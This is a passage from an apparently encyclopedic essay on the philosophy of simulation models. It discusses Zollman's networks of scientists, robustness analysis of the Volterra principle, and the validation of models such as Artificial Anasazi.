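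More specific laws would help, but economics and sociology have few, and these have exceptions. She therefore argues that defenders of credibility must say which kind of possibility a toy model is about, what knowledge should guide judgements of credibility, and how people acquire that knowledge.

Judging by credibility can also lead people to reject something possible. Models of animal contests allowed for stable patterns that seemed absurd, such as animals always giving up their territory to newcomers. Sugden notes that Maynard Smith later learned of a few apparent cases in nature and concluded that such patterns were possible but unlikely.

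One can at least begin the three tasks for Schelling's model. The relevant possibility is roughly what could happen among people who choose homes as people actually do. The relevant knowledge is about the parts of the process: many people dislike being heavily outnumbered, they notice who lives nearby, and some of them move as a result. Researchers can learn these things from surveys and observation without a theory of segregation, and the program then calculates their combined effect. But the combination may be unrealistic even if each part is realistic. For example, people who dislike their street may be unable to afford a home on another one, and the checkerboard model does not include this constraint.

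### How-possibly explanations

Many philosophers now describe the output of toy models as how-possibly explanations. William Dray introduced the term in 1957, in work on history. Šešelja adopts a more recent definition by Philippe Verreault-Julien. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", perhaps with some initial conditions, while a how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that p because q". For example, "Chicago is segregated because its residents have mild preferences" is a how-actually explanation, and putting "it is possible that" in front makes it a how-possibly explanation. Grüne-Yanoff writes in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* that the process, the background conditions and the result may all be merely possible.

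Šešelja also distinguishes how-possibly explanations by what people know about the conditions under which q would bring about p. In a causal how-possibly explanation, they know the conditions, though these may not hold in the case that interests them. In an epistemically opaque one, they may not know what the conditions are, let alone whether any real case meets them. This opacity differs from the kind Humphreys described, because a user could follow every step of a program and still not know where in the world its result would hold.

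Her example is a model of scientific communication by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who was interested in the history of stomach ulcers. In the 1950s, a large study reported that no bacteria live in the human stomach, and researchers dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. About thirty years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that is the main cause of ulcers. Zollman wondered whether the mistaken result had spread too widely.

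The model treats scientists like gamblers choosing between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, describe a version in which one theory succeeds in 50% of trials and the other in 49.9%. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of both theories. In every round, they run 1,000 trials of the theory they currently think better, then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of their contacts. Communities settled on the better theory most often when each scientist heard from only two others, and least often when everyone heard from everyone. When everyone shares everything, an unlucky run of early results can turn the whole community against the better theory, and nobody keeps testing it. The ranking reversed when scientists began with firm opinions, because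 misleading results did not sway them as quickly.

From this, Šešelja draws an epistemically opaque how-possibly explanation: a community might abandon the better of two theories because information flows too freely. The model alone does not show how large the community must be, how much data it must collect or how its members must choose theories for this to happen in real science.

### Whether a bare possibility is worth having

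Defenders of highly idealised models often answer criticism by saying that the models offer only how-possibly explanations. Frey and Šešelja argue that this defence fails for models like Zollman's. They borrow a caricature from Paul Pfleiderer, in which an imaginary economist tries to explain why people drink alcohol. The economist leaves liver disease, drunk driving and job loss out of the model as distortions, keeps the pleasant buzz, and finds that people do best to drink whenever they are awake. The model shows a possibility of a sort, but nobody learns anything about real drinking from it.

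Frey and Šešelja agree that an imaginary situation can be informative. For example, a model in which every agent is biased may help people understand what bias does. But people understand something better only if they can work out what would happen if some part of it changed. The drinking model changes so much at once that it supports no useful inference of this kind. They think the same is true of Zollman's model until someone finds out which of its idealisations produce the result. Until then, researchers can use it as a source of ideas but not to explain why scientists abandoned the bacterial hypothesis.

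This argument succeeds against using the model to explain the ulcer case or to advise scientists to communicate less, but it is less convincing against using the model as a counterexample. Zollman's scientists are a counterexample to the claim that sharing more evidence must always help a group of rational inquirers, whether or not real laboratories resemble them. The drinking model is also a counterexample, but to a claim nobody held, that no imaginable creature could do best by drinking all day.

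Šešelja has since defended a use of this kind in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*. She says Zollman's model proves that, in the abstract, what is rational for each individual may be bad for the group. She compares the model with formal theories of knowledge, which are useful even though some assume that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. She treats whether the model's conditions ever occur in real science as a separate question.

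### Simulations in place of thought experiments

Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman go further and argue that some uses of a model need no validation. According to Šešelja, they hold that a modeller who only wants to illustrate a possibility can rely on arguments that the assumptions are plausible and on simplified episodes from history. Pesonen's *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* reports that they compare simulations with thought experiments. A philosopher who imagines how a group would behave is also running a model, but it is an untested mental one that nobody else can inspect. A program makes every assumption explicit and may produce a result that nobody would have imagined.

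It is hard to imagine how a process with many interacting parts will turn out, which is a good argument for simulating it. If you ask people to imagine a town where everyone is happy to be outnumbered two to one, most will probably picture a town that stays mixed. Few could follow a hundred households through several rounds of moves in their heads. We don't need census data to show that such guesses are unreliable.

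But a simulation improves on a thought experiment only by checking what follows from the imagined situation. It doesn't check whether that situation could occur, so Sjölin Wirling's question about background knowledge remains. Plausibility also does little to protect against error. Weisberg and Muldoon's claim that mavericks help followers seemed plausible until others found the coding mistake behind it.

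Pesonen describes another benefit that does not depend on accuracy. People who work with a model gradually learn to think with it, much as chess players learn to recognise patterns without calculating every move. They can then apply what they have learned to a less familiar process. Zollman adapted his model from an economic model by Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which people learn from their neighbours' choices. Weisberg and Muldoon's hills of scientific significance resemble the "fitness landscapes" that biologists use to think about evolution. In both cases, according to Pesonen, the borrowed model shaped how researchers thought about science before anyone ran the new program.

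Researchers developed the concept of transient diversity in this way. It is the idea that a scientific community does better if its members test rival theories for a while before they agree. Zollman found that sparse communication or stubborn opinions could maintain such diversity. Later modellers produced it with scientists who occasionally test a theory they do not favour, with scientists who are slow to change their minds, and with biases between groups. Pesonen thinks that these findings, which would be confusing as rival explanations of a single historical episode, together reveal a general principle that different mechanisms can put into effect. Researchers with very different intuitions about society can discuss such a principle more easily when they share a model that expresses it.

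Since a concept is neither true nor false, it makes little sense to ask whether data confirm it. Pesonen would judge a model used in this way as one judges an analogy, partly by whether it leads people to good hypotheses and correct inferences. People learn how the model behaves this way, but they need separate arguments before they make claims about real science. A familiar model can also give them a false sense that they already understand real science. The scientists in Zollman's model never argue with one another or compete for funding, and a researcher who has come to think of theories as slot machines may forget to ask whether either matters.

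## Testing whether a result depends on the model's assumptions

To find out whether an assumption matters, a modeller can change it and run the model again. Philosophers call this robustness analysis, and a result is robust if it survives the change. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman's *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the model's numbers, such as the share of like neighbours that Schelling's agents demand. It has structural robustness if it survives changes to the rules, such as letting discontented agents search the whole board instead of taking the nearest suitable square. It has representational robustness if it also appears in a different type of model, such as one that replaces the counters with equations for the share of each colour in each district.

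Šešelja divides the field slightly differently, using "sensitivity analysis" for changes to the numbers and "derivational robustness analysis" for changes to the idealisations. The boundary between numbers and rules is not sharp, since the size of a neighbourhood may be a setting in one program and a fixed rule in another.

### Poisoning predators and prey

Weisberg and Reisman took their example from ecology. There was less fishing in the Adriatic during the First World War, and predators came to make up a larger share of the catch. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then in each unit of time:

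change in prey = rV − aVP

change in predators = abVP − mP

Without predators, the prey would grow at rate r. Predators take aVP prey, where a measures how easily they catch prey. Each prey caught adds b predators on average, and predators die at rate m.

The populations are in balance when neither changes. Dividing the first line by V then gives r = aP, so there are r/a predators. Dividing the second by P gives abV = m, so there are m/(ab) prey. The number of predators per prey is therefore:

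(r/a) ÷ (m/(ab)) = rb/m

In this model the populations usually rise and fall in cycles, but their averages over a full cycle equal these balance values.

If a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at rate d, the prey's growth rate falls to r − d and the predators' death rate rises to m + d, so the ratio of predators to prey becomes (r − d)b/(m + d). With r = 1, m = 0.5 and b = 0.1, there are 0.2 predators per prey before spraying. A poison of strength 0.1 lowers this to 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.15. The number of prey also rises, because more predators die and it takes more prey to replace them. If the prey are pests, the farmer has made things worse. The Volterra principle is that a poison harmful to both species shifts the balance towards the prey. Fishing has the same effect as the poison, so a pause in fishing favours the predators.

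The principle holds for any positive values of r, b and m, provided the poison is not strong enough to wipe out the prey, because it always makes the top of the fraction smaller and the bottom larger. To test structural robustness, Weisberg and Reisman considered a version in which the prey also run short of food as their numbers grow. The table shows the effect for a habitat that can feed at most 2,000 prey, with a set at 0.01 and the other numbers as before:

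| | Prey | Predators | Predators per prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food, no poison | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited food, poison | 600 | 90 | 0.15 |
| Limited food, no poison | 500 | 75 | 0.15 |
| Limited food, poison | 600 | 60 | 0.10 |

The poison lowers the ratio in both versions. The original model's endless cycles are not robust in this way, because they die out once food is limited.

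Some changes need no new runs at all. Real predators get full, so the catch per predator may level off when prey are plentiful. Let c stand for the catch per predator at the point of balance, whatever it depends on. Predator births then match deaths when bc = m, and prey growth matches losses when rV = cP. Together these give P/V = r/c = rb/m, the same ratio as before, for every possible rule about how much predators catch. (Under some of these rules, the populations swing away from the balance point, so the ratio says less about what they will do.)

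Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) point out in *Argumentative Landscapes* that modellers usually have to try many versions of an agent-based model to show that a result is general, because a program will not run until every detail is filled in. Weisberg and Reisman tested representational robustness, which is whether a result holds in a different kind of model, by building two models made up of individual animals. These models involve chance and whole numbers, so a population can die out by bad luck, whereas Volterra's equations allow it to recover from a tiny fraction of an animal. The Volterra principle held in the individual-based models too.

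Weisberg and Reisman concluded from these comparisons that if the growth of the prey mainly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mainly controls the number of prey, then a general poison will favour the prey, other things being equal. The "if" part describes what the models have in common. Finding out whether it is true of a particular orchard requires studying that orchard.

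### Whether agreement between models is evidence

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", which became the slogan of robustness analysis. He thought that when several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably does not depend on the details of any of them.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence that their shared result is true. Whatever the models all imply must be true if we know that at least one of them is true, but idealised models are normally all known to be false, and then their agreement does not guarantee the result. Ten maps copied from one faulty survey would agree about the position of a road even if the survey had put it in the wrong place. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means for models to be independent, since the variants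 are usually adapted from one original and keep most of its assumptions.

Levins replied that the models share a core that may well be true, and that only the assumptions around it are unrealistic. If the result follows from the core combined with each alternative assumption, and the alternatives cover all the possibilities, then it follows from the core alone. The derivation with the catch per predator has this form, but most simulations do not, because nobody can run every alternative.

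Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni developed this defence for economics in 2010. They separated a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the mechanism of interest, from tractability assumptions, which economists make only so that they can derive a result. In Volterra's model, the assumption that predators limit the prey is substantial, while the assumption that every predator is equally likely to meet every prey mostly makes the mathematics easier. If a result still holds when modellers replace one tractability assumption with another, there is less reason to think it is an artefact of the original one. Evidence for the substantial assumptions still has to come from observation.

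Sugden had argued that comparing models with other models cannot help anyone get from models to the world. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that he takes the idea of a model as a separate little world too literally. They hold that using a model means drawing inferences with the help of equations or a computer, much as people use pen and paper to multiply large numbers. Since some of the premises are false, the user needs to know whether the conclusion depends on them. Finding that it does not makes the inference more reliable, and so can justify more confidence in the conclusion even without new data about the world.

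In *Buyer Beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova answer that modellers typically replace one false assumption with another. A result that holds on both square and hexagonal boards does not depend on squares, but it may still depend on something the boards share that no real city has. To show that an idealisation is harmless, the modeller would have to replace it with a true assumption, which is often impossible. They conclude that robustness analysis is better at suggesting causal hypotheses than at confirming them, which fits Alexandrova's view of models as templates.

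In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that varying a test helps if the new version can rule out a rival explanation of the result that earlier tests left open. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one explanation was that they were alive. Testing pollen from a hundred more plants would not have ruled out that explanation, but testing powdered rock did, because its particles jiggled too.

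The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose an ecologist thinks there is a 50% chance that Volterra's result comes from the way predators and prey limit each other, a 30% chance that it comes from the assumption of unlimited food, and a 20% chance that it comes from treating animals as continuous quantities. The result still holds in the version with limited food, which rules out the second explanation and raises the probability of the first to 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. It also holds in a model of individual animals, which rules out the third. Testing other values of r and m would not change the probabilities, because none of the three explanations predicts that the result would fail.

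Schupbach's account seems to support part of each side's position. Robustness analysis can be strong evidence about which assumptions produce a result in the models. It is evidence about an orchard only if we have reason to believe those assumptions hold there, so Orzack and Sober are right that agreement among false models is not enough. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova are also right, because a rival explanation that no variant has tested is still possible.

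### Scientists who communicate less

Few simulation results have been tested this way as much as Zollman's finding that scientists who share less can be more reliable. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) adapted the original version of the model from economics. In it, medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose effectiveness everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. They can find out which only by using the new treatment.

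As in the slot-machine version, researchers start with random opinions and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. Those who are more than 50% confident in the new treatment use it, and the rest use the old one. Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring, and each hears only from the two people next to them. The wheel is a cycle in which one member is also connected to everyone. In the complete network, everyone hears from everyone else.

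Suppose the old treatment works half the time, the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and each researcher treats ten patients per round. A success is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is better, so by Bayes's rule each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5. Each failure multiplies them by two-thirds. A researcher who is 60% confident in the new treatment has odds of 3 to 2. If only four of her ten patients recover, the four successes and six failures multiply her odds by 4/9, to 2 to 3. She is now 40% confident and returns to the old treatment. She may well have been unlucky, because a treatment that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of curing four or fewer patients out of ten.

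Zollman gives an example of how such bad luck spreads. Four researchers are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that the new treatment is better, so only the last two try it. It is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening. Each result multiplies the odds by two-thirds. If all four share their results, their confidence falls to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody uses the new treatment again, and since the old one provides no information about it, nobody discovers the mistake. If the most confident researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would still have been about 56% confident. She would have given the new treatment to more patients, and their recovery might have changed everyone's mind.

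Zollman ran each network 10,000 times, with the new treatment always the better one. The cycle was again the most reliable network and the complete network the least, with the wheel in between. But the complete network was much faster when it did succeed. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, the best predictor of success was low density, meaning that few of the possible connections existed.

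Densely connected researchers changed their minds together, and after disappointing results about four times as many of them switched treatments as in a sparse network. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the chance that nobody would be using it in the next round was almost three times as high in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of six. Zollman concluded that speed trades off against reliability, and that a community of more isolated scientists is preferable when accuracy matters most. He added in a footnote that the three networks ranked the same for any setting of the parameters.

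### How much depends on the numbers

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested the claim in that footnote. In Zollman's runs, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times per setting, with success rates for the new treatment from 50.1% to 70% and with 4 to 100 researchers. For ten researchers, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and to zero when it worked 52.5% of the time or more.

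This is because misleading results become rare as the success rate rises. A treatment that works 50.1% of the time will cure fewer than 500 patients out of 1,000 in about 46% of batches, so a batch is hardly more informative than a coin toss. At 52.5%, this happens in only about 5% of batches, so a sparse network has far fewer misleading results to keep from spreading.

Large communities have a similar advantage, because somebody usually gets representative results. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Smaller batches of patients instead increased the cycle's advantage, because researchers reconsidered their choice after seeing only short, unrepresentative strings of results.

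Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was more accurate, so Zollman's ranking never reversed. But sharing less noticeably improved accuracy only when there were few researchers, they collected little data per round and the treatments barely differed. In other settings, it just slowed the researchers down.

They describe this as a small part of the range they tested, but it may not be a small part of real research. They chose the range of success rates, which went up to 70%, and in some fields researchers may mostly compare treatments that differ very little. The simulation cannot show how common such cases are.

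In a preprint of the same article, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) raised a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to advise scientists. To know whether they should share less, the scientists would need to know how much better the new treatment is, but that is what they are trying to find out. The preprint also argued that recruiting more researchers or treating more patients is always a better remedy than sharing less, and that if neither is possible, data are scarce and the community should not ignore any. This last step is doubtful, because in the preprint's own simulations, researchers who ignored some of the data ended up right more often precisely when data were scarce. Such a community would have to decide how long it is willing to wait for a more reliable answer.

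### How much depends on the rules

Other modellers changed the rules, and some found the same effect in quite different models. Patrick Grim placed rival hypotheses along a line, and the height of a curve above each point showed how good that hypothesis was. His agents could copy better hypotheses from their contacts. Agents in sparse networks were again better at finding the highest peak, because well-connected agents tended to gather on a lower one.

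Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman dropped the assumption that scientists always use the option they think best. They gave eight agents a choice between an option that always pays nothing and one that pays 1 on average but varies so widely that it loses money almost half the time. Agents who tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time did better in a cycle, while those who tried it 35% of the time did better in a complete network, because someone was always collecting evidence about both options and everyone could benefit from it. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the average payoff or reduced its variation, both effects shrank.

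It is unclear how much real scientists explore in this way. Each scientist would benefit from leaving the unpromising work to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kummerfeld and Zollman found that agents who decide for themselves explore less than is best for the community.

Frey and Šešelja (2020) kept the inquiry difficult but gave the scientists some inertia, so that they did not abandon a theory as soon as its rival looked better. With this change, more communication helped. It also helped in a model by AnneMarie Borg and colleagues, in which scientists explore two rival research programmes made up of arguments. Arguments in one programme may attack arguments in the other, and a scientist may accept a claim without knowing about an objection a colleague has found. Sharing that objection corrects a mistake, whereas scientists in Zollman's model share only success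 rates, which may be misleading. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added agents who try to sway the community towards a fixed view regardless of the evidence, and better-connected networks again did better.

The word "communication" also means several things in these models. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) included three of them in one simulation. Ten agents collected evidence about a true hypothesis for 100 rounds. In parallel runs with the same evidence, they either shared the evidence itself, averaged their degrees of belief with their neighbours', or announced only whether they believed the hypothesis. A fourth group did not communicate.

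When agents interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing it worked best. When some agents overrated the evidence and others underrated it, averaging worked best because their errors partly cancelled out. If the evidence was also weak, biased agents who shared it did worse than those who kept it to themselves. The yes-or-no announcements did worst overall, and sometimes led the whole group to reject the true hypothesis even when the evidence for it was strong. Agents treated each announcement as fresh evidence, so a few early doubters could convince their neighbours, whose announcements then reinforced the doubt.

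Assaad's agents received new evidence in every round whatever they believed, whereas Zollman's stopped learning about the new treatment once they gave it up. This difference helps to explain why sharing evidence was safe for Assaad's unbiased agents. Zollman noted in 2007 that his scientists could not have got stuck in the same way if they had been passive observers. In Schupbach's terms, the comparison is useful because it tests a specific explanation of Zollman's result, namely that shared bad luck does lasting harm only when it also stops agents from getting new evidence. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not test this explanation cleanly.

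Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether less connected groups solve problems better. In computer-based studies by Winter Mason and colleagues (2008) and by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), participants in different networks worked on problems, and the less connected groups did better. In another such study, by Mason and Duncan Watts (2012), the more connected groups did better. According to Šešelja's *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method* (2026), participants in that study could use existing ideas without getting stuck on a solution that was merely better than its close alternatives. One would expect mixed results if the effect of connectedness depends on the task, but volunteers solving puzzles for a short time are not much like scientists choosing between theories over decades.

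Šešelja now lists four conditions for Zollman's result. Scientists must not begin with extreme opinions, they must pursue only the theory that currently looks best, the question must be difficult, and work on one theory must reveal nothing about its rival. With Daniel Frey and Christian Straßer, she also asked whether the model could explain the long neglect of the bacterial theory of ulcers. To match that episode, they selected runs in which a community tested both theories for a long time before agreeing on the wrong one. Dense communication helped explain why communities agreed on the wrong theory in general, but not in these runs. Bartosz Radomski, Šešelja and Kim Naumann (2021) reject the usual history of the episode.

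Zollman (2025) himself now writes that network structure and belief have no simple relationship, and that a network's effect depends on the learning problem and other features of the community.

### Judging a family of models

How much these findings damage Zollman's result depends on what it is used for. Rosenstock and colleagues give an example in which robustness hardly matters. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that words could not get their meaning by convention unless some language already existed. Brian Skyrms built models in which simple learners with no language come to use signals with settled meanings. One such model is enough to refute Quine's claim, even if it works only under special conditions. Zollman's original model likewise remains a counterexample to the claim that sharing more evidence always helps.

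Rosenstock and colleagues think most readers wanted more from Zollman's model. They call it a "how-potentially" model, which draws attention to something that might be going on in real communities. The effect is worth investigating further if it is fairly robust, or if there is reason to think that its special conditions occur in real science.

Aydinonat and colleagues generalise the point that a model's value depends on its use. Beisbart treats a simulation as an argument in itself, but Aydinonat and colleagues point out that philosophers usually want to conclude more than the program can establish. The run is then one premise in a longer argument, and some of the other premises often go unstated. They therefore think one has to ask what the model must show for the argument to work and what other models in the same debate have shown, as well as whether the model resembles its target and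 whether its result is robust.

Their example is the family of models that grew out of Weisberg and Muldoon's hills of scientific significance. Considered individually, the members look poor. The original had coding errors, and most of the later ones reached different conclusions by changing several assumptions at once. Considered together, they reveal what the conclusions depend on:

- Thoma replaced mavericks and followers with "explorers", who seek approaches very different from other people's, and "extractors", who seek similar but not identical ones. She found that dividing the labour between them helps only if scientists are flexible enough in choosing new topics and know enough about each other's work.
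- Samuli Pöyhönen found that scientists do not need to learn from one another on smooth hills, but that on rugged ground, with many peaks and valleys, a mixed community does better than one made up entirely of mavericks.
- Alexander and colleagues used landscapes with adjustable ruggedness and found that learning from others helps on some and does harm on others.

If changing an assumption makes a result disappear, we learn that the argument needs that assumption. Anyone arguing that real science benefits from a mixture of mavericks and followers now has to show that research topics are rugged in the relevant way. The 2009 article alone did not show that this question mattered, and Alexander and colleagues say that very little is known about it.

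Some models in a family also serve purposes that the original did not. Shahar Avin adapted the hill landscape to study research funding, and used the results to argue that funders might get better science by awarding some grants by lottery. Aydinonat and colleagues hold that this argument does not depend on Weisberg and Muldoon's claims about mavericks. It needs its own defence, including reasons to think that the landscape fairly represents the options funders choose between.

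This approach could make almost any model look worthwhile, since even a bad one can lead people to build better ones. Aydinonat and colleagues partly guard against this by separating what a model's builders claimed for it from what the family of models eventually supports. They say that the landscape family supports no single overall conclusion about diversity in science, and that basing science policy on such toy models is premature.

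Comparing the models in a family also cannot test the assumptions they all share. They usually take their basic picture of research from the first model, so Orzack and Sober's doubt about independence applies to families too. Variants of Zollman's model may change the network, the size of the batches and the scientists' habits, but still assume exactly two theories with fixed rates of success. Comparing these variants cannot show what happens when scientists can improve a failing theory or invent a third. The models by Grim and by Borg and colleagues are especially valuable because they replace the slot machines with a different picture of research. Their results differ on whether more communication helps, so anyone advising real scientists would first have to establish which picture fits their field.

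## What a match with data or a correct forecast shows

To test the assumptions that a whole family of models shares, modellers need data about the target. Validation means checking that a model represents its target well enough for a stated purpose. Modellers can check the inputs, by finding out whether real people behave as the agents do, or the outputs, by comparing the pattern the program produces with the real one. An input check might test whether families really leave when fewer than a third of their neighbours are like them.

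A model can pass a check of its output against data and fail a check of its assumptions, or the reverse. Schelling's program might reproduce a city's 76% share of same-colour neighbours even if nobody there cares about their neighbours' colour. A program with accurately surveyed preferences might still produce the wrong map of who lives where because it leaves out rents.

### From fitting to forecasting

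A model is easiest to match to data the modeller has already seen. *Methods for Exploring Simulation Models* (2019) defines calibration as varying a model's unknown parameters step by step to shrink the gap between its behaviour and the observed behaviour. With enough parameters, a modeller can make almost any model fit the data this way.

Suppose the average share of like neighbours in a city was 60% in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 70% in 2000. In one model, the change in the share falls by two percentage points each decade, from six to four to two and so on. In another, the rise shrinks by a third each decade. Both models fit the three figures perfectly, but the share returns to 60% by 2050 in the first and levels off at 78% in the second.

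A harder test is to calibrate the model on some of the data and see whether it reproduces the rest. Held-back data help only where rival models give clearly different results. If the modeller had held back a figure for 2010, the two models would have given 72% and 72.7%, so the census figure would hardly have helped in choosing between them. Held-back data also stop being a test if the modeller keeps revising the model until it matches them, because the model has then been fitted to them too.

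A forecast removes that temptation, since nobody knows the answer yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between predicting a single value, a range and a general tendency. If segregation has risen for decades, a correct forecast that it will keep rising is weak evidence for a model, because extending the trend would have given the same forecast.

Many policy models offer conditional projections rather than forecasts. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if some condition held. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded to it. The government imposed a lockdown the same month, so the condition never held and the actual death toll could neither confirm nor refute the figure. Researchers can still check a projection's assumptions, such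 as how often infected people die, and compare the scenarios closest to what happened with the actual outcome. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) report in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* a criticism by Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues that governments relied on this model for decisions when it may have been adequate only as an illustration.

### Adequate for a purpose

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. It is a fallacy to conclude that a model is right because the data match it, since they may match a wrong model too. Natural systems are also open, so influences from outside the model can change the result. Oreskes and her colleagues preferred to say that a match confirms a model, and that confirmation is always partial.

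Their warning applies to anyone who treats "validated" as a permanent label. It has less force against the philosopher Wendy Parker's standard of adequacy for a particular purpose. Whether a model is adequate can depend on the user and the circumstances as well as on how closely the model resembles its target. For example, even an accurate city model is no use to a planner who must decide within a week if the model takes a month to run.

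*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* gives an example from climate science. Scientists excluded some of the latest generation of models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. This is consistent by Parker's standard, because a model may exaggerate warming and still be good enough for estimating another quantity.

Judging a model's adequacy is still difficult. The obstacles Parker lists in *Model Evaluation* (2024) include too few observations, opaque models, the need to assess many assumptions together and uncertainty about how to measure a model's quality. All four arise in the best-known attempt to match an agent-based model to a real society.

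### Regrowing a valley's history

Long House Valley covers 96 square kilometres of north-eastern Arizona. Ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, whom archaeologists long called the Anasazi, farmed maize there until they abandoned the valley around 1300. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) tried to reproduce the valley's history from 800 to 1350 with a model usually called Artificial Anasazi.

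The land in the model is far more realistic than Schelling's board. Tree rings, pollen and sediments record how wet the valley was, and the team used these records to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year. *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, a later re-implementation by Marco Janssen, lists yields on the general valley floor of 514 kilograms per hectare in a severe drought and 961 in a very wet year.

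Each agent is a household of five people who together eat 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store up to 1,600. In spring the household adds its stores to the harvest it expects, judging by last year's. If the total is less than 800 kilograms, it has to move. It takes the nearest hectare that nobody farms or lives on and that could feed five people, and if there is none, it leaves the valley. It then looks for a place to live within a kilometre of the field, on less productive land and as close to water as possible. New households form when daughters reach about 16. The agents do not trade, fight or hold ceremonies.

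An early version reproduced the ups and downs of the population but had far too many households. Whenever the team changed the agents' settings to reduce the number, the population collapsed too soon. They then let households differ in how long they lasted, how long they stayed fertile and how likely they were to split. This introduced six adjustable numbers, and the average harvest and its variability brought the total to eight. The team searched systematically for the values that brought the yearly number of households closest to the archaeological record. In the best fit, the average harvest was about 60% of its original setting, and the setting for variability was 0.4 instead of 0.1.

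With these values, the simulated population followed the historical curve closely, but was too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high at its peak just after 1100. The simulated settlements moved northwards over time, as the real ones did, and clustered along the boundaries between zones of the valley. The search for these values had used only the total number of households, so the settlement locations were a partly independent check. But the clustering is weak evidence, because the model requires households to live near their field and on poorer land than the field, which tends to place them near such boundaries.

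The model's biggest failure was that its simulated valley still had a reduced but substantial population in 1300, by which time the real valley was empty. From this mismatch, Axtell and colleagues reasoned that if the land could still have fed some people, something other than the environment must have led them to leave, such as a collective decision by a community that had become too small to keep up its institutions. They also suggested that malnutrition and epidemics together might have killed more people than the model allowed for.

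This is a reasonable use of a failed match, but it depends on the model's estimate of how many people the land could feed after 1270 being accurate. That estimate rests on harvest settings the team chose to make the population curve fit. If those settings were too generous for the last decades, the land could not have fed the people who "could have stayed".

The historical curve is also partly an estimate. Diamond (2002), in *Life with the artificial Anasazi*, explains that the "actual" population is the number of house sites in use at a given time multiplied by five people per house. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that judging data by their adequacy for a purpose can fail when different people produce and use them. In Arizona, the archaeologists helped build the original model and knew what their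 counts could support, but later modellers downloaded the curve and had to take more on trust.

### How much the households contribute

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model to find out why it matched history. He compared it with a much simpler calculation that has no household decisions. This calculation counts the hectares that could feed a household each year and uses that number, the valley's carrying capacity, as the population. The household rules improved the fit only modestly over this count. The match with history depended mainly on two parameters that adjust the carrying capacity.

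A rough calculation shows why those two numbers, the average harvest and its variability, have such a large effect. In an ordinary year, the model gives farmland in the north and middle of the valley a base yield of 821 kilograms per hectare. Suppose plot quality follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and the variability setting as its standard deviation. With the original settings of 1.0 and 0.1, a plot needs a quality of at least 800 ÷ 821, or 0.97, to feed a household, and about 60% of plots qualify. With settings of 0.6 and 0.4, it needs 800 ÷ (821 × 0.6), or 1.62, and only about 6% qualify. These two adjustments therefore cut the number of usable plots by about nine-tenths before any household makes a decision.

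When Janssen calibrated the count of usable plots on its own, the best settings were almost the same as for the full model. *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* gives an average harvest of 0.54 or 0.56, depending on how the yearly errors are summed, and a variability of 0.4 in both cases.

So the climate record determines most of the curve's shape, and the two harvest parameters set its height. The match is some evidence that the valley's Ancestral Pueblo population followed the amount of good farmland until shortly before the end, but very little evidence that families took the nearest free field.

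### Different rules with the same result

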